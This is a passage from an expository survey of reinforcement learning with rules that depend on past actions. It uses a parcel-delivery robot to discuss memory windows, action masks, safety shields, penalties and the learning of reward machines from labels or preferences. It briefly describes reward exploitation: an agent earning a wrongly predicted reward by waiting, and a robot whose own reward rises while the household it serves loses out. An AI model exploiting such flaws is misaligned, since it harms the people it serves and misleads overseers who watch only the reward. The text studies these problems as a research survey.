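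q(1 − 2q)/(1 + q),

which reaches a maximum of about 0.101 at q ≈ 0.22. With no memory at all the robot earns 0.067, and with two past actions it earns 0.333. The same kind of calculation applies to the hour-long rule, again allowing the robot to randomise when its window contains no delivery.

| Rule | Past actions in the window | Share of the best possible average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two waits | 0 | 20% |
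| Two waits | 1 | 30% |
| Two waits | 2 | 100% |
| One hour | 0 | 14% |
| One hour | 1,800 | 22% |
| One hour | 3,598 | 95% |
| One hour | 3,599 | 100% |

A window one action too short hurts performance badly under the short rule but not under the long one, where the robot can add a random extra wait with little loss. A window that covers only half the hour is barely better than no window.

If a reward is given only once, any fixed window of recent actions will eventually fail to show whether the agent has already received it. If the window holds 100 actions and the robot waits 100 times after its first delivery, its observation is the same as if it had never delivered, but the next delivery earns 0 instead of 1. A single flag recording whether the robot has delivered fixes this for episodes of any length. Similarly, 22 flags would be enough to record which Crafter achievements an agent has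 unlocked.

An agent with a short context window can still complete long tasks if its surroundings show what happened earlier. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned from recorded games to find diamonds in Minecraft. Its episodes last 60 minutes, but its context holds only 192 frames, or about ten seconds at the game's usual 20 frames per second. It does not have to remember making a pickaxe if the pickaxe is still in its inventory. A reward given only the first time an event happens would be harder to predict from ten seconds of play if the event left no trace.

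Designers can also combine a window with a summary. The Stratego program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) receives the last 32 moves, along with a counter for a rule that ends the game in a draw after too many moves without a battle. The counter is a fraction of the limit, so after 50 such moves it is 0.5 if the limit is 100 and 0.25 if the limit is 200. When the researchers tested the program with the longer limit, it did better if they had trained it with the shorter one. They suggest that the shorter limit discouraged time-wasting and so produced better games to learn from.

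A summary is compact because it leaves out everything its rule does not need, so it may stop being sufficient if the rule changes. If the household later wanted three waits between deliveries, neither the old counter nor a window of two actions would be enough. The whole history would still work, although it keeps getting longer.

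## Water valves and cooldowns: enforcing the rule with an action mask

A designer can also leave the past out of the reward and the observation, and use it in a rule that removes actions. HeartSteps does something similar when the phone's owner may be driving, and so does AlphaZero when it rules out illegal repetitions in Go. Action masks work well for cooldowns, which make an agent wait a minimum time before it repeats or reverses an action.

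*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank with a valve on its inflow. The agent must learn to use as little energy as possible, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

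### A valve that must keep its setting

Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule about wear in a forward-looking temporal logic, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that, so the three seconds include the step of the switch. A matching formula covers the switch from closed to open.

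The water level does not show when the valve last switched, so that information must be stored separately. A small automaton can do this by tracking the valve's setting and a lock, which is the number of further steps the valve must keep that setting. A switch sets the lock to 2, and each later step lowers it by 1 until it reaches 0, like the counter c at the door. With two settings and three lock values, the automaton has six states. The example in the table starts with a half-full tank whose valve has been closed for a long time.

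| Step | Setting so far | Lock | Action removed | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed | 0 | none | open |
| 1 | open | 2 | close | open |
| 2 | open | 1 | close | open |
| 3 | open | 0 | none | close |
| 4 | closed | 2 | open | close |
| 5 | closed | 1 | open | close |
| 6 | closed | 0 | none | either |

### Avoiding dead ends

Checking each rule separately can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose the tank contains 94 litres and the agent opens the valve. In the worst case, the level is 96 after one second and 98 after two, when the lock is still 1. Closing the valve would break the rule about wear, but leaving it open could bring the level to 100, which the specification forbids.

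Alshiekh and colleagues avoid such dead ends with a shield, a mask that also accounts for later steps. It removes "open" whenever the valve is closed and the level is above 93 litres. Opening the valve at 93 litres is safe because three seconds of full inflow raise the level to 99 at most, and the agent can then close the valve. Once the valve is open, the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

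*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains how a program computes a shield by treating the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. The program starts with a list of the unsafe states. It keeps adding states from which the environment can force a move to a listed state, whatever the agent does, until there are none left to add. The shield then removes every action that could lead to a listed state. The game for the water tank has 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed its shield in less than a second. They also prove that a shield removes an action only if, according to the model, that action could eventually lead to a violation.

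Looking ahead cannot help if the rules are impossible to satisfy. Koenighofer and colleagues note that no shield exists if there is no safe action, and that the practical solution is to relax the requirements. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this when two masks conflict. The agent follows the more important mask wherever that mask forbids something, and the other mask everywhere else. This always leaves an allowed action if each mask leaves one on its own, but the agent ignores the less important rule whenever the more important mask forbids something.

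### Experiments with shields

In their tank experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues placed the shield after the agent, so that it replaced unsafe actions instead of removing them from the agent's options. They tested Q-learning and SARSA, each with and without the shield. All four combinations reached an optimal policy, and the shielded agents got there much sooner, though the paper shows this only as learning curves. The result supports enforcing the rule during training, but the experiment did not test a mask that removes actions before the agent chooses.

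In another of their experiments with a rule about the past, a robot on a 9 × 9 grid had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster. An unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never scored as high as the shielded agent or an unshielded agent without them.

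### Masking inside a policy network

A policy network usually scores each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. To mask an action, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, whose exponential is effectively zero. Suppose the door robot can deliver, wait or return to the depot, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

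| Action | Score | Exponential | Probability | Probability with delivery masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| Return to depot | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.269 |

The mask rescales the two remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Waiting is still 2.72 times as likely as returning to the depot.

The mask also changes what the network learns. Suppose the robot waits and the return that follows is 1. Without a mask, a basic policy-gradient method changes the three scores in proportion to −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090. With the mask, the proportions are 0, +0.269 and −0.269, so the score for delivering stays the same. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy.

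### Masks compared with penalties

The usual alternative to a mask is to let the agent try forbidden actions and penalise it for them. In 2020 Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in a simple real-time strategy game, where agents earned points by collecting resources and bringing them back to base. To act, an agent had to select one of its own units by location, and it usually had only two, so a random choice was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map but only about 0.35% on a 24 × 24 map. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for invalid actions. The table shows average scores over four runs, using the best of the four penalties for each map.

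| Map | With mask | Best penalty setting | Trained with mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The penalty was also hard to tune. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 matched the mask's score, while a penalty of 1 discouraged exploration so much that the agents scored nothing. Agents on the larger maps often learned to avoid invalid actions without learning to collect resources.

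Recent work suggests a reason why masks help. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, point out that an agent without a mask learns to avoid an action in the many states where it is useless. Because the network uses the same parameters everywhere, the action also becomes less likely in the rare state where it is essential. Under certain conditions, they prove that after T updates, the probability of the action on the agent's first visit to that state is at most

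e^(−K)/n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the total suppression over those updates.

The test used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. To descend to the next floor, the agent must be standing on a ladder and have killed at least eight monsters on the current floor, so even the mask for this action depends on a count of past events. Without a mask, the agent's probability of choosing to descend when it could fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

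The unmasked agents eventually recovered. After a billion frames, the masked agents scored 4% to 13% higher, depending on the type of network, and in a simpler version of the game the scores were almost the same. Masking therefore mainly saved training time in these tests. Invalid actions in Craftax have no effect and carry no penalty, so this experiment compares masking with doing nothing about invalid actions, not with penalizing them.

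One problem Stappert and colleagues studied is closer to a rule about the past. Their agent had to manage peak loads but could switch something off only a limited number of times. It never learned to do this effectively without a mask. But their masks also contained expert advice about good actions, so some of the benefit may have come from that advice.

The door robot has very few actions and can easily find the permitted ones, so a mask would probably help it less during training than it helped these agents. The mask's main advantage for the door robot is a simpler reward.

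### The door robot under a mask

If a mask removes D (deliver) while c is above 0, a memoryless reward of 1 for D and 0 for W (wait) is enough to produce the pattern D, W, W. Any three consecutive steps then contain at most one delivery, so no policy can beat this pattern's average reward of 1/3 per step.

This works because a blocked robot has nothing to do but wait. Now suppose that at each blocked step, an errand appears with probability 1/2. An errand takes two steps and earns 0.2. If the robot starts one at c = 2, it finishes just as the next delivery becomes possible, but starting one at c = 1 delays the delivery by a step. The table compares a robot that accepts every errand with one that sees the counter and accepts errands only at c = 2. Each cycle begins with a delivery.

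| When an errand appears | Probability | Accepts every errand | Accepts only at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At c = 2 | 1/2 | 1.2 in 3 steps | 1.2 in 3 steps |
| At c = 1 but not at c = 2 | 1/4 | 1.2 in 4 steps | 1 in 3 steps |
| At neither | 1/4 | 1 in 3 steps | 1 in 3 steps |
| Average cycle | | 1.15 in 3.25 steps | 1.1 in 3 steps |
| Average reward per step | | 0.354 | 0.367 |

A robot that sees only that delivery is blocked cannot distinguish c = 2 from c = 1. It does best by accepting every errand, rather than refusing them all (0.333) or accepting them at random, and so gets about three-fifths of the extra reward that the errands could provide. If each errand earned more than 0.4, accepting all of them would be best even for a robot that saw c, so hiding c would not reduce the reward.

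The simplest solution is to include the counter c in the robot's observation. Including the robot's last action would also work, since c is 2 only immediately after a delivery. A recurrent network could learn to remember that action, but some tools don't allow this. One is the masked version of PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, in the widely used library Stable-Baselines3 Contrib. According to the library's documentation, this version does not support recurrent policies, so a designer who uses it has to put the counter in the observation.

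### When breaking the rule is worth it

The mask blocks an early delivery even when the parcel is urgent enough to justify breaking the rule. Suppose the parcel is worth 5 if it arrives at once and nothing if it arrives later. Delivering it early annoys the household, which lowers the reward by 2, from +1 to −1, so the robot would still gain 5 − 2 = 3 by breaking the rule.

The early delivery also resets the counter, which sets the robot back by one step at c = 2 and two steps at c = 1. The robot usually earns 1/3 per step, so the net gain is 2.67 at c = 2 and 2.33 at c = 1. Under a strict mask, the robot forgoes this gain, which equals what it normally earns in seven or eight steps.

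The designer could exempt urgent parcels from the mask. This works well if every parcel is either clearly urgent or clearly not. If urgency is a matter of degree, the designer has to choose a cutoff. Here, delivering early pays off at c = 2 if the parcel is worth more than 2.33, and at c = 1 if it is worth more than 2.67. These cutoffs depend on how much the robot would otherwise earn, so the designer has to work out a trade-off that the agent could have learned.

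A penalty leaves this trade-off to the agent. *VAM* (2026), which studies action masking in chess, adds the mask to the state, gives a fixed penalty for any action the mask excludes, and then ends the attempt. A finite penalty makes the mask a soft constraint, but in the limit of an infinite penalty, the best policy never breaks the rule.

At the door, where the robot carries on after a mistake, suppose each delivery earns 1 and an early one also incurs a penalty k. Delivering at every step then averages 1 − k in the long run, compared with 1/3 for D, W, W, so it is the better choice if k is below 2/3. If k is above 2/3, D, W, W is better, but the robot can still deliver a parcel early if it is urgent enough. However, the penalty depends on c, so the reward needs memory again, and the robot has to see c to choose well.

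Koenighofer and colleagues also note that an agent trained with penalties may still choose unsafe actions after training. A mask is therefore better for a rule the agent must never break, and a penalty is better for a rule with legitimate exceptions. A designer can combine the two, for example by masking delivery at c = 2 and penalising it at c = 1.

Stappert and colleagues suggest another way to make a mask less rigid when the actions have a natural order, such as how many items to produce. The mask can permit every action within a chosen distance of the one given by a rule of thumb. They also warn that a mask can hurt performance if it is too restrictive or enforces a poor rule of thumb.

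### Errors in the record and the model

A mask is only as reliable as its record of the past. If a camera misses a delivery, the mask leaves D available and the robot delivers again. As in the example with the reward machine, the household's average reward falls from 0.333 to 0.286 when the camera misses one delivery in ten. But if the robot earns 1 for every delivery it actually makes, the extra deliveries raise its own average to 0.357, so a designer who monitors only the robot's reward would see an improvement.

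A shield's guarantee also depends on its model of the environment. If 3 litres a second flowed into the tank instead of the assumed maximum of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could cause an overflow. The model doesn't have to include everything, though. For the tank, it must include how fast the water level can change, but not how much energy the heater uses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically for some simulated grid worlds.

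Where absolute safety is impossible, a shield can limit the risk. Koenighofer and colleagues describe shields that permit an action if the agent can still keep the probability of an accident over a set number of steps below a limit. In their example, an agent can take a risky action once and stay within the limit, but repeating the action exceeds it. The shield permits the action every time, because the agent could always behave safely afterwards. Adding past risks to the shield's memory would prevent this, but they say such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious.

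Sometimes nobody knows the mask in advance, or working it out takes too much computation. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) give the example of designing a building, where checking whether each change is permissible may require extensive simulations. They criticise using penalties to learn the mask because whether an action is allowed is fixed, but penalties treat it like a noisy reward. An agent that has tried a forbidden action once has no reason to try it again.

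In their model, a weighted sum of d known features determines whether an action is valid, and each attempt reveals the exact sum for that action. An agent can therefore work out that some actions are forbidden without trying them. If it avoids those actions, every mistake gives it new information about the weights, and it makes at most d mistakes. If the door robot did not know how long the household wanted it to wait, it could similarly learn the rule by trying each waiting time once, but it would still need to remember when it last delivered.

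### Removing the mask

An agent trained with a mask may behave badly without it. The door robot's reward was 1 for every delivery, so its training gave it no reason to wait. If the designer removed the mask, the robot would deliver at every step, and the household would receive −1 for every delivery after the first. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say the shield must remain active after training.

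Huang and Ontañón's agents kept between 43% and 84% of their scores after the researchers removed the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues report a much larger drop in Craftax, from as high as 45.6 to −0.9. They explain that the network had never learned to tell when an action was valid because the mask was active at every step of training.

When Zabounidis and colleagues trained a network to predict which actions were valid, its predictions were about 99% accurate. With the predicted masks, their best agent scored 43.2 in Craftax, compared with 48.8 with the true masks and 43.9 for an agent that had never used a mask. The agent could therefore work without the true mask, but it lost the advantage of having trained with one.

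Their predictor worked from the current observation. That would not be enough at the door, where the view is the same whether or not the household would welcome a delivery. The designer would have to give the predictor c or another record of recent deliveries. Alternatively, the designer could include c in the robot's observations and penalise the robot during training whenever it tries to deliver early, while a shield replaces each such attempt with a wait. The robot could then learn to wait without disturbing the household, although Alshiekh and colleagues warn that this kind of training does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

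## Learning what must be remembered from rewards and human judgements

A designer can give the door robot a counter only after working out that recent deliveries matter. A household, however, may be able to say that Monday's deliveries were fine and Tuesday's were annoying, but not why. A learning algorithm then has to discover both the reward and what to remember.

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) study this problem when each label is a single score for a whole trajectory. Someone watching a video of a robot may well judge later events in light of earlier ones, but they point out that most earlier methods assume a person rates each moment independently and adds up the ratings.

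Two logs from the door show how the usual assumption fails.

| Log | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| D, W, W, D | +1, 0, 0, +1 | 2 |
| D, D, W, W | +1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 |

Suppose the household reports only the totals. A memoryless model that assigns x to a delivery and y to a wait predicts 2x + 2y for both logs. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 1, which is wrong for both logs, and more logs of the same two kinds would not improve it. A model with memory can fit both totals exactly.

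### One score for a hundred steps

In Early and colleagues' Charger task, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the state contains only its position. Each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to the agent's charge, up to a maximum of 1. Each step in a treasure zone earns a reward equal to the charge. Ignoring travel time, 50 steps of charging followed by 50 in the treasure zone would earn 50, while 20 steps of charging followed by 80 in the treasure zone would earn 32.

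The researchers generated 5,000 trajectories from random actions, keeping a wide range of outcomes, and labelled each one with its total reward. Their model was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with a hidden state of just two numbers. At each of the 100 steps, the network updates these numbers and predicts a reward from them and the current position and action. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the sum of its predictions and the label.

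Many sets of step rewards add up to the same total, but the network has to use the same rules for all 5,000 trajectories, which narrows the possibilities. A recurrent network could still match the totals with the wrong step rewards. Because every trajectory lasts 100 steps, it could keep a running total and assign all of it to the last step. Early and colleagues therefore also compared the predicted step rewards with the true ones, which the network had never received. In another task, this comparison showed that an older design predicted the step rewards poorly even though it predicted the totals best.

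On the Charger task, the memoryless model had a mean squared error of 7.783 on the totals, compared with 0.125 for the best recurrent model, or typical errors of about 2.8 and 0.35. On step rewards, the error was 0.025 for the memoryless model and 0.001 for the recurrent one. When the researchers plotted the two hidden numbers, they could recover the agent's charge from them, even for an agent that moved in and out of the charging zone.

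New agents then learned from the recurrent model's reward, and they received the model's two hidden numbers along with their own position. Across four tasks, they did nearly as well as agents that had the true reward and the true hidden state. Agents that had the true reward but only their position did very badly because, like the door robot that could not see its counter, they could not see the hidden state that the reward depended on.

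All these labels came from reward functions that the researchers wrote, not from people. To imitate human mistakes, they swapped labels between trajectories. On almost every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best recurrent model did as badly as the memoryless one with correct labels. Human errors may be less random than these swaps. For example, people tend to judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, and a recurrent model could learn this bias as part of the preference. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should maximise the biased score or correct for the bias.

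### A key the agent never collected

A learned memory can go wrong, as it did in another of their tasks, where the agent must collect a key before the treasure zone earns any reward. In one test, the researchers sent the agent straight to the treasure zone without the key and left it there. The model's hidden state gradually drifted to the values that normally meant "has the key", and the model began to predict rewards. An agent that discovered this error could earn the predicted reward by waiting in the zone.

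Early and colleagues suspect that their selection of training data caused the error. Half the trajectories reached the treasure after collecting the key, but the researchers did not specifically select any that reached it without the key. As a result, when the agent stayed in the treasure zone for a long time, it almost always had the key. They suggest adding trajectories that break this link. The household's labels could mislead a learner in the same way. If the robot happened to make all its hasty deliveries in the evening, the learner could not tell from the totals whether the household disliked the haste or the time of day.

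### Inferring a machine from contradictory rewards

If the agent receives a reward at every step, contradictory rewards can reveal that it needs to remember something. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* defines a reward conflict as two steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. If rewards are deterministic, a single conflict proves that the reward depends on something the state leaves out. The learner then looks for a small reward machine whose states account for every conflict.

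Suppose the door robot records the following four steps, and the learner knows nothing about the household's rule.

| Step | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | deliver | +1 | In the starting state, A, a delivery earns +1 |
| 1 | deliver | −1 | The machine has moved to another state, B |
| 2 | wait | 0 | There is no conflict |
| 3 | deliver | −1 | The machine is not in A |

The simplest machine that fits the four steps is a reasonable guess, but it is wrong. It has two states, and the first delivery moves it permanently from A to B, so only that delivery earns +1.

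A second log, D, W, W, D with rewards +1, 0, 0 and +1, shows the mistake, and no other two-state machine fits both logs. The first log shows that a delivery in A leads to B. Since the last delivery in the second log earns +1, the two waits before it must return the machine to A, so a wait in B must lead to A and a wait in A must leave the machine there. But then the machine would also be in A after the wait at step 2 of the first log, and the delivery at step 3 would have earned +1. The learner needs a third state, and the counter c fits both logs. Neither log shows whether the early delivery at step 3 of the first log restarts the waiting period, so the learner would need more data to recover the full rule.

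*Detecting Hidden Triggers* automates this reasoning with integer linear programming, a standard method for optimising whole-number choices under constraints. The program assigns a machine state to the beginning and end of every logged step. Each episode must start in the same machine state, and each step must begin in the state where the last one ended. The same step from the same machine state must always have the same result. The program starts with two states and adds another whenever no assignment satisfies these rules. Among machines of the same size, it chooses the one with the fewest events that change the machine's state.

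An agent then learns with this machine. If a new episode contradicts the machine, the program adds that episode to its data and searches again. Unlike the reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues, this method doesn't require anyone to name the important events beforehand.

On the four Office World tasks, the agent reached the best possible behaviour every time, but the search became much slower as the tasks grew more complicated. The table gives averages over ten runs.

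| Task | Machine states found | Episodes in the search | Total search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2 | 4 | 0.1 seconds |
| Deliver mail | 2 | 8 | 0.6 seconds |
| Deliver both | 3.2 | 39 | 70 minutes |
| Patrol four rooms | 4 | 44 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The complete machine for delivering both items has four states. In some runs, the agent settled on one order of collection and never gathered evidence about the other, so a smaller machine fit everything it had seen. The agent still behaved optimally in these runs, although it had not learned the complete machine.

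Intermediate rewards make the search much easier. In another task, an agent cooks breakfast once or twice, eats it and leaves. Cooking gives a reward of −0.1 the first time and −0.3 the second, and eating gives 1 for an undercooked meal or 2 for a well-cooked one. The search took 4.4 seconds with these rewards and about 18 minutes when the environment gave only the total at the end. In a harder version with washing-up, the search took 154 seconds with intermediate rewards and found no stable solution in more than 27 hours without them. Each intermediate reward records part of what has happened, so the program has fewer possible explanations to consider.

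To save time, the search in these experiments did not let a machine return to a state it had left. This restriction suits a task with a beginning and an end, but the door's machine returns to c = 0 after every two waits, so the two door logs require four states instead of three. Longer logs would require more states for each new round of deliveries. The method also assumes that rewards contain no randomness.

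### Inferring a machine from comparisons

People are often better at saying which of two options they prefer than at giving each a number. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, present REMAP, an algorithm that learns an automaton partly from such comparisons. It adapts L*, the method that Gaon and Brafman used, by replacing questions about the value of a particular sequence with questions about which of two sequences ends with the better outcome, or whether the outcomes are equally good. For example, the household might compare the last delivery in D, D with the last delivery in D, W, W, D.

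REMAP represents the value of each sequence as an unknown. If the teacher judges two sequences equal, REMAP merges their unknowns, and if the teacher judges one better, it adds an inequality between them. When two histories share the same unknowns for every continuation tested so far, the algorithm treats them as the same machine state. A solver then picks numbers that satisfy the inequalities, and the teacher checks the resulting machine.

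If the machine gives any sequence the wrong value, the teacher supplies one such sequence with its correct value. REMAP therefore learns from values as well as comparisons. The order of +1, 0 and −1 alone would not show how much worse an early delivery is than a wait, and the robot needs this information when it has an urgent parcel.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct machine after at most n + k − 1 proposals, where n is the number of machine states and k is the number of possible values. REMAP attaches values to states instead of arrows, so the door's machine needs four states, including separate ones for deliveries that earned +1 and deliveries that earned −1. With three possible rewards, the household would check at most 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 machines.

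Checking even one machine completely would be hard for a person. In a second version of REMAP, the teacher instead tests each machine on randomly chosen sequences. To be 95% confident that the final machine is wrong on at most 1% of sequences, the teacher must test 369 sequences for the first proposal and 993 for the tenth. This 1% limit applies to sequences drawn in the same way as the test sequences. A trained agent may produce very different sequences, and the machine could be wrong more often on those.

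The researchers tested both versions on 14 tasks from Office World and a similar crafting game. REMAP always found the right machine with complete checks, and over 100 runs per task with random checks, it was more likely to do so when the teacher tested more sequences. The teachers were programs whose answers never conflicted. A household that changed its mind could give conflicting answers, leaving REMAP with a set of inequalities that has no solution.

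### Does training for reward teach an agent what to remember?

A designer could skip these searches, give the agent a recurrent network and hope that it learns the right memory while maximising reward. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tests this with automata whose state the agent cannot see. At each step, one symbol appears, usually 0 or 1. With probability 1/2 the agent chooses the symbol, and otherwise the environment picks it at random. The agent sees every symbol. At the end of the episode, it receives a reward of 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

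In the parity task, the agent wins if the total number of 1s is even. An agent that tracks whether the count so far is even can always win when it controls the last symbol and wins half the time otherwise, so the best possible success rate is 0.75. Random play wins half the time, which is 67% of the best rate.

Allchin mainly used a GRU, another common recurrent network. When he trained it directly to output the automaton's state, it was always correct, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so the network can hold the necessary memory. To find out whether an agent trained only on reward had learned to keep this memory, he trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the automaton's true state from the network's internal activity.

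With a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the agent scored 66% of the best possible rate on parity, about the same as random play, and the probe did no better than guessing. Training five times as long did not help. On another task, making a binary number divisible by 3, the longer training raised the score from 51% to 95%, and the probe could then recover much of the state. PPO, a stronger algorithm, reached about 80% on parity.

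The divisibility task gets harder with larger divisors because the agent has to track more possible remainders. The table gives PPO's results over five runs. Its last column compares the probe's improvement over guessing with the same figure for a network also trained on the true state.

| Divisor | Share of best possible reward | Share of reference memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 99% |
| 5 | 72% | 52% |
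| 7 | 65% | 61% |
| 9 | 75% | 55% |
| 11 | 46% | 31% |

### Rules that never let the agent forget

Allchin found a warning sign that a designer can check for before training, which is that the automaton is a permutation automaton. In such an automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so distinctions between states are never lost and the agent has to keep track of them from the first step to the last. The door's machine is not a permutation automaton, because a delivery sets c to 2 whatever it was before. If only every third delivery were welcome, the machine would be a permutation automaton, since each delivery would advance the count by one and a wait would leave it unchanged.

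He trained agents on 153 new random automata with three to seven states, five times each. The probe counted as recovering the state if it achieved at least half of the possible improvement over guessing. Reward counted as high if it was at least 85% of the best possible rate.

| Result | Permutation automata | Other automata |
|---|---|---|
| State not recovered | 86 | 20 |
| State recovered, but reward below 85% | 8 | 13 |
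| State recovered and high reward | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 103 | 50 |

The pattern held when Allchin used a more flexible probe, moved the threshold for recovery, or tested the networks on random play. The totals do not measure how common such failures are, because he chose the sample to include many permutation automata. The type he expected to be hardest makes up only about 1% of suitable random automata. There were also 20 failures among the other automata, so the absence of the warning sign does not rule out failure.

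Agents rarely earned high reward without the right memory, doing so in only 2 of the 106 cases in which the probe failed. Low reward, however, occurred both with and without that memory. When the agent had to make a sequence end in 1000, the probe recovered most of the state, but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. On a task based on barcode check digits, the reward was also low, but the probe did no better than guessing. The first agent needs to make better use of information its network already carries, while the second has yet to learn the information it needs.

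Part of the difficulty may be that an untrained agent's early choices have little effect on its average reward. In the parity task, one random symbol later in the episode makes an even or odd total equally likely, unless the agent responds to that symbol. An untrained agent does not respond, so its early choices affect the average reward only through episodes in which no later symbol is random. With ten steps left, the probability that none is random is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Allchin proves a similar limit for many permutation automata, but only for agents that ignore later symbols. An agent can avoid this limit by first learning how to act near the end of the episode.

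Changes to the task helped too. With divisor 5, adding an action that left the remainder unchanged raised the score from 50% to 89%. In another version, an extra signal that showed the true state 10% of the time and was random otherwise raised the score to 90%. Also training the network to predict this signal added little on sequences of ordinary length, but raised the score on much longer ones from 61% to 80%.

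Allchin also extracted automata from seven real records of processes such as loan applications and hospital billing. Agents learned all seven automata, none of which was a permutation automaton. The automata were small approximations of the real processes, so this result is limited evidence that practical tasks are easier.

### Rewards that train the memory

Malegaonkar and colleagues show that an agent can receive frequent rewards and still learn nothing about what to remember. In their invisible-path task, where a wrong step sends the agent back to the start, they changed only what earned a reward. The table shows success rates over ten runs for two recent recurrent designs, with and without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places.

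| Reward variant | RetNet | RetNet with bonus | GatedDeltaNet | GatedDeltaNet with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 16% | 56% | 17% | 63% |
| Reward for progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 67% | 65% |
| Reward for re-entering known cells | 7% | 55% | 2% | 62% |
| Small penalty for wrong steps | 0% | 55% | 0% | 58% |

A reward machine with one state can reproduce the reward for success because it only has to detect that the agent has reached the goal. The agent needs to remember the path to get there, but the reward does not depend on that memory, so it does not train it directly. A reward for progress does, and when it was used, the exploration bonus became unnecessary or harmful for most networks. The reward for re-entering known cells was as frequent as the progress reward, but it encouraged agents to stay where they were.

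The penalty had the largest effect. It was only 1/128 per wrong step and did not change the best policy, yet every network's success rate fell to zero. The agents learned to stay on safe cells until time ran out. Two exploration bonuses, one 2.6 times as large as the penalty and the other 0.3 times as large, each solved the problem, so the bonus did not have to outweigh the penalty.

The door robot could fall into a similar trap. Until it has learned some memory, it does worse by delivering often than by never delivering. If it learned to wait before it had learned any memory, it would never collect the experience it needed to learn the counter.

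In another task, an object near the start indicates which way the agent should turn at a distant junction. The agent sees only a 3 × 3 area, so it has to go and look at the object. Three of the five recurrent networks did no better than chance without a bonus, but reached 91% to 98% with one of the bonuses. The agent has to remember only one of two possibilities, which even the older networks could do once the agent had found the object.

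In the third task, the agent had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order. This required no exploration, so the bonuses made almost no difference, as expected. The two older networks, GRU and LSTM, succeeded about 90% of the time. RetNet never succeeded, although it had been far better than both on the invisible path. A designer therefore cannot choose a network from its results on a different kind of memory task. These experiments used small worlds and a single learning algorithm, so the ranking of the networks may not hold elsewhere.

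### Comparing steps and comparing histories

An agent can also learn from preferences without a numerical reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues study this for long problems in which a person compares pairs of state-action combinations. The preference margin M(z, z′) measures how strongly the person prefers z to z′, and M(z′, z) is its negative. One policy beats another if the margin between a random step from its long-run behaviour and a random step from the other's is positive on average. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it.

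This method can represent preferences that go in a circle. Suppose a person compares robot movements by position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Movement A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. No numerical reward can reproduce these preferences, because A's reward would have to be higher than itself. If the three preferences are equally strong, the best policy uses each movement a third of the time.

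Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some memoryless policy, which may choose actions at random, is optimal even among policies that use the agent's whole history. Their proof assumes that, under any fixed deterministic policy, the agent's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts. They also prove that an optimal policy can be found in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. In 13 simulated robot tasks lasting up to 2,048 steps, their method learned more efficiently overall than one that learns from comparisons of whole trajectories, and it was clearly worse on only one task. They calculated the preferences from an ordinary numerical reward in 11 of the tasks, so only two tested circular preferences.

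The theorem might seem to remove the need for memory, but it holds because the person compares single steps. At the door, the only comparison is between delivering and waiting. Let m be the margin in favour of delivering. If one policy delivers on a share p of its steps and another on a share q, the average margin between them is

p(1 − q)m − (1 − p)qm = (p − q)m.

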